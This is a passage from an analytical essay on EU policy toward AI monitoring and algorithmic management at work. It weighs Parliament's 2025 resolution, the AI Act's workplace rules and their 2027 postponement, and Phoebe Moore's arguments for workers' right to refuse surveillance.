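The European Parliament adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) on 17 December 2025, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions. The resolution asks the European Commission for a proposal once the Commission has assessed the likely impact. Parliament has to ask because it can't propose EU laws itself. Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* reports that the centre-right European People's Party had the word "legislative" removed from the request.

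The resolution would extend protection to every worker and employer in the EU. It cites a 2024 survey in which 26.5% of EU workers had their performance monitored by a computer program, far more than a law on platform work would cover. Employers would have to consult on new systems and updates that directly affect matters such as pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time. They could not process data on workers' emotions or, with narrow exceptions, their private communications. A human would have to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline.

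Several of the article's ideas also appear in the 2023 draft. Employers would include psychosocial risks and "undue pressure" in their safety assessments, overseers would have authority to override the software, and workers could request a review of a system that threatened their health. Both texts draw on the Platform Work Directive, and the resolution does not cite the article, so the overlap does not show that Moore influenced Parliament.

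Parliament's resolution deals with inspectorates much better than the draft does. It calls for them to have adequate resources, technical expertise and access to information about the systems. It would also protect workers from retaliation when they exercise their rights, whereas the draft only refers workers who report a risk to the channels defined in the EU's whistleblower directive. The draft expressly protects overseers, and the resolution has no equally explicit protection for them. Neither text gives workers a veto.

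The Commission was already considering a law. Its timeline, *Quality jobs for companies and workers in Europe*, shows that it began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act on 4 December 2025, about two weeks before the vote. In March 2026, it repeated to Parliament its commitment to respond with a legislative act, subject to the outcome of the consultation. In the headline of *Algorithmic management at work*, Agence Europe described the Commission's intentions as vague.

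In July the Commission opened a second round of consultation, with algorithmic management as one of five areas for action (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The ETUC replied, in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, that the Commission's options were not ambitious enough and that non-binding measures would not bring the change workers needed. According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the Commission was also revising its workplace and display screen directives, partly to address psychosocial risks. In August the Commission had still not confirmed whether the act would be one directive or several laws.

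Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped it would adopt the proposal in early December. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and if it were a directive, each country would have to pass its own law. For the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, countries had until 2 December 2026 to do this. The day before that deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only three of the 27 member states had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia.

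## The 2025 critique of the EU AI Act: consent, refusal and resistance

Neither the 2023 draft nor Parliament's resolution would let the pickers refuse the armband. Moore had proposed a right to refuse in *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (2020), the study of workplace surveillance that Parliament commissioned. In it, Moore considers what consent means under the GDPR, which requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. One is the person's consent, which must be "freely given". Moore argues that workers need their wages to survive, so they may agree to monitoring they would otherwise reject.

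European data-protection authorities largely accept this. Moore quotes their 2017 opinion that employees are "almost never" in a position to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely.

According to the study, nearly 50 workers volunteered at the Dutch company that gave its staff FitBits. A shared dashboard showed everyone's data to colleagues and managers. The volunteers were happy with this at first, but by the end they were asking whether managers might use the data to judge their performance. They had agreed before they knew what the company might do with the data, so even consent given without fear can be poorly informed.

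Moore suggests that consent could expire after a set period, an idea she takes from the legal scholar Bart Custers. Workers could also control the monitoring software, and would have an "inviolable right to opt out altogether". She doubts that transparency can replace consent. In an experiment from the 1990s, Stanton and Farrell found that participants who knew more about how an electronic monitoring system worked felt they had less personal control. One old experiment can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that explaining a system makes people feel freer.

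The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) published an options brief with the study, under the same title. The brief proposes that unions negotiate over whether a tracking system is necessary, and that not adopting one should be "a viable option". A shop that can prevent theft without filming its staff all day should do so. Every member state would introduce co-determination, and unions would give or withhold consent on behalf of the workforce.

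### From consent to refusal

In *Workers’ right to the subject* (2024), Moore objects that data law puts shoppers, citizens and workers into one category, the "data subject", although their power to say no differs greatly. A shopper who dislikes an online shop's tracking can buy elsewhere, but a worker who refuses an employer's tracking may lose their livelihood. Moore uses the "right to the subject" to mean people's ability to define who they are, which she thinks they lose when an employer profiles them.

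Moore overstates how uniformly the law treats people. The GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules for employment, and the guidance she quotes singles out employees. Employers use the GDPR's six grounds to justify processing data, so removing one restricts the employer. Moore mistakenly treats the grounds as protections for workers, arguing that workers are worse off because they usually can't rely on consent and so have only five grounds with which to "defend themselves".

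However, an employer that can't rely on consent can claim a "legitimate interest" in the data and never ask the pickers for permission. They may object, but the employer can continue if it shows compelling reasons. The law stops employers from relying on meaningless consent but leaves the pickers without a real choice, which a right to refuse would give them.

Moore's reasoning also applies to refusal. If a picker's consent is unreliable because they fear for their job, the same fear will stop many pickers from refusing. A right to refuse would therefore need strong protection against retaliation, or the workforce would have to exercise it together.

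The 2024 article contains another reason to prefer collective refusal. Moore cites research on delivery work showing that platforms use data from the fastest riders to set the pace for everyone. If half the pickers in the warehouse took off their armbands, the other half could still push the target up. Moore calls co-determination a good way to limit the worst abuses, and it suits this problem better than an individual opt-out.

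Consent was by then also a theme of Moore's work for unions. In *Phoebe Moore*, an interview for the European Trade Union Institute's magazine HesaMag, Neslen (2024) reports Moore's view that AI monitoring leads to stress, anxiety and more struggles over consent.

### What the 2025 article credits and attacks

Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon (2025) applied this argument to the AI Act in *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work*. Petrucci teaches law at Essex and Muldoon works at its business school. Their commentary appeared in *Global Political Economy*, a journal Moore edits, as part of a symposium by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work (AIPOWW). This Essex project studies AI policy in several jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, China and Canada, and how governments balance the interests of business and workers.

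The article is more favourable to the Act than its call for resistance suggests. It describes the Act as probably the strongest legislation relevant to workers' rights in the world so far. It approves of the Act's high-risk classification of AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring. Article 26(7) of the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

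Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In the article's example, software may detect that someone in a video is coughing, but may not infer that a worker is sad. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of an email.

Article 2(11) may be the most useful provision for Moore's purposes. It allows the EU and member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and it also allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

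Moore and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Act puts business first. Part of their evidence is that ChatGPT's release disrupted the legislative process, whereas strikes and recessions did not. But ChatGPT was disruptive because the draft regulated systems by their intended purpose, and a general chatbot has no single purpose. Legislators responded by adding rules for the companies that make such models. The episode shows that a product can disrupt legislation, but it shows little about whether the product's maker controlled the outcome.

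Their evidence about who wrote the law is better. Parliament gave joint charge of the file to its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties. The article names five other committees that appointed members to draft opinions (culture, environment, transport, legal affairs and industry), and the employment committee is not among them. Unions had a marginal role but were not excluded. They lobbied, as the article describes at length, and the duty to notify workers' representatives is close to part of what they wanted.

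The article's central complaint is that the Act gives workers no way to opt out. This is correct, but Article 2(11) of the Act would allow a member state to create a right to refuse, or a union to negotiate one.

### Three errors about the Act

Moore and colleagues write that the Act classes all AI systems used in employment as high-risk, but Annex III lists particular uses, and an assistant that drafts a supervisor's emails is not one of them. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The maker decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment. The observatory's own EU report, AIPOWW's *European Union*, records that national governments added a similar filter to their negotiating text in 2022.

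A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Ranking pickers by speed is profiling, so the armband would be high-risk if its software counts as AI. It may not count if it only averages last week's picking times. Moore's complaint about weak protection still holds after the correction, since the Act covers fewer workplace systems than the article suggests. The European Commission has since drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

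The article also says that employment systems must be tested in a sandbox, a controlled environment where developers try out systems under a regulator's supervision. The Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, but developers choose whether to use them. High-risk systems must instead pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Makers of employment systems carry out this assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. Correcting the error strengthens the article's case, because the Act has one fewer safeguard than the article claims.

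Moore and colleagues misread the corrigendum, or official correction, that Parliament published in April 2024 after adopting the Act on 13 March. They argue that it shifted the Act towards business by inserting phrases about supporting and "boosting innovation", but those phrases were already in the text adopted in March. The italics they take for late insertions probably mark differences from the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

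The broader point still holds, because the business agenda was in the open from the start rather than slipped into the Act at the last moment. As the article notes, the Commission wrote in 2020 that it wanted to promote the development and deployment of AI. The 2021 proposal already contained a sentence preventing member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows it. Article 2(11) matters because it gives that permission where workers' rights are concerned.

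### Which rules apply in December 2026

When the article appeared, most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, which the National Law Review calls the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It therefore also postpones the duty to notify workers under Article 26(7), which is in the third section.

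| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| Freedom to adopt stronger worker protections, Article 2(11) | In force since February 2025 |
| Employers' duty to support staff's AI literacy | In force, with small amendments |
| General transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
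| High-risk duties for employment systems, including notice to workers and trained human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

A retailer could therefore introduce the armband today without giving the notice that the AI Act will later require. It would still have to consult workers under the OSH Framework Directive and tell them about data collection under the GDPR.

Although Moore and colleagues criticised the Act, they wanted its protections to arrive on time. When executives of 46 large companies asked for a two-year pause, the article argued that this would increase the risks to workers. The companies got a 16-month delay for employment systems. That fits the article's claim about business influence, but the delay also had a practical purpose. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that it gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards showing makers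 how to comply.

### From explaining systems to resisting them

In 2023 Moore and her co-authors wanted employers to explain their systems so that workers could help make them safer. The 2025 article questions whether transparency is enough, arguing that being told about surveillance doesn't make a person feel less watched. It calls for political resistance as well as regulation, and asks why unions have hardly discussed abolishing AI at work.

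This is partly a return to Moore's position of 2018, when she put workers' solidarity ahead of law. The report by the observatory, AIPOWW, also moves away from her middle period. AIPOWW thinks it isn't enough to rely on labour law to protect workers, or to give them isolated categories in technology law, because almost any use of people's data can affect them at work. AIPOWW doesn't say in the report which further law would protect them, and safety law remains the only remedy for which Moore has drafted provisions.

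Moore's attitude to AI's benefits has changed more sharply. In 2019 she listed benefits alongside the risks in each of her cases. Before the 2025 symposium, Errichiello interviewed her for the European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy in *A manifesto for digital & AI rights from the left*, and asked about AI's potential both to empower and to harm. Moore replied that she does not write about potential benefits because she considers forecasting them a "cognitive error". She also said that technologies should replace some jobs, and that factory robots are better for people where retraining and new jobs follow.

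Those answers are hard to reconcile, unless Moore objects only to what companies now sell as AI. Her refusal to look for benefits also weakens the 2025 article's uncited claim that there is little evidence of long-term benefits to workers. Workers deciding whether to refuse a system also need to know what they would give up, such as the relief from eye strain that Moore described in 2019.

### Refusal or regulated use

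Most European unions want the use of AI to be regulated. As Moore and colleagues report, the ETUC asked for risk assessments before employers introduce AI, consultation, and human oversight of important decisions. The German services union ver.di wanted workers to be able to understand and contest AI decisions, and collective agreements to cover the use of AI. UNI Global Union, which represents service workers, called for strict limits on surveillance and for retraining where AI replaces jobs. The European Transport Workers' Federation wanted mandatory consultation. The unions took these positions in the debate over the Act, not in response to Moore.

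Some scholars and policy writers defend the same general position. The legal scholars Atkinson and Collins propose trained "Technology Representatives" in workplaces, fewer legal barriers to collective negotiation, and a right to contest decisions. *Protecting workers' rights in digitalised workplaces*, an article for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, argues, as Moore does, that the AI Act protects workers too little, but calls for workplace systems to be "inclusively governed".

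There are good reasons to prefer their approach. An individual right to refuse would do little for agency workers on short contracts. Some monitoring also protects people. Moore's 2020 study mentions that GPS tracking helps protect delivery drivers in Nigeria from highway robbery. A miner at Boliden who opted out of the location system would be harder to rescue.

Workers can use monitoring against their employer. The Las Vegas housekeepers' case relied on data from the app, which would not have existed if they had refused to use it. The digital-rights group EFF describes similar tools for gig workers. UberCheats checked the mileage that Uber paid its drivers for, and StopClub, in Brazil, makes it possible for drivers to refuse low offers together.

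Moore's fullest reply is *Consent, coercion, colonialism*, a manifesto that appeared in February 2026. In it, Moore, Bloom and Nunes (2026) argue that a right to consent needs an equally strong right to refuse, with protection against losing work or essential services. Wherever a task can be done without collecting personal data, that method would be the default. Employers would have to let people use their tools fully without profiling them. They want to abolish coercive biometric systems, but say they are not simply calling for "wholesale abandonment" of digital technology. They add that legislation alone is not enough and that unions and other movements must press for these changes.

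For the pickers, the default might be a printed list of items. This proposal is more workable than the 2025 article's talk of abolition, and Moore and colleagues recognise that refusal is useless if people lose their jobs for it. But they don't explain how an inspector would prove that a warehouse stopped offering someone shifts because they chose the printed list, or what should happen when one person's refusal endangers others.

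The two sides are closer if the workforce holds the right to refuse collectively, as the 2020 brief proposed. If pickers' representatives had co-determination over the armband, they could reject it or accept it with the target capped at 100 items an hour. They could also make an exception for emergencies, and an agency worker would not have to refuse alone. The 2025 article says that "workers should be given the right to refuse", but does not specify whether each worker or the whole workforce would decide.
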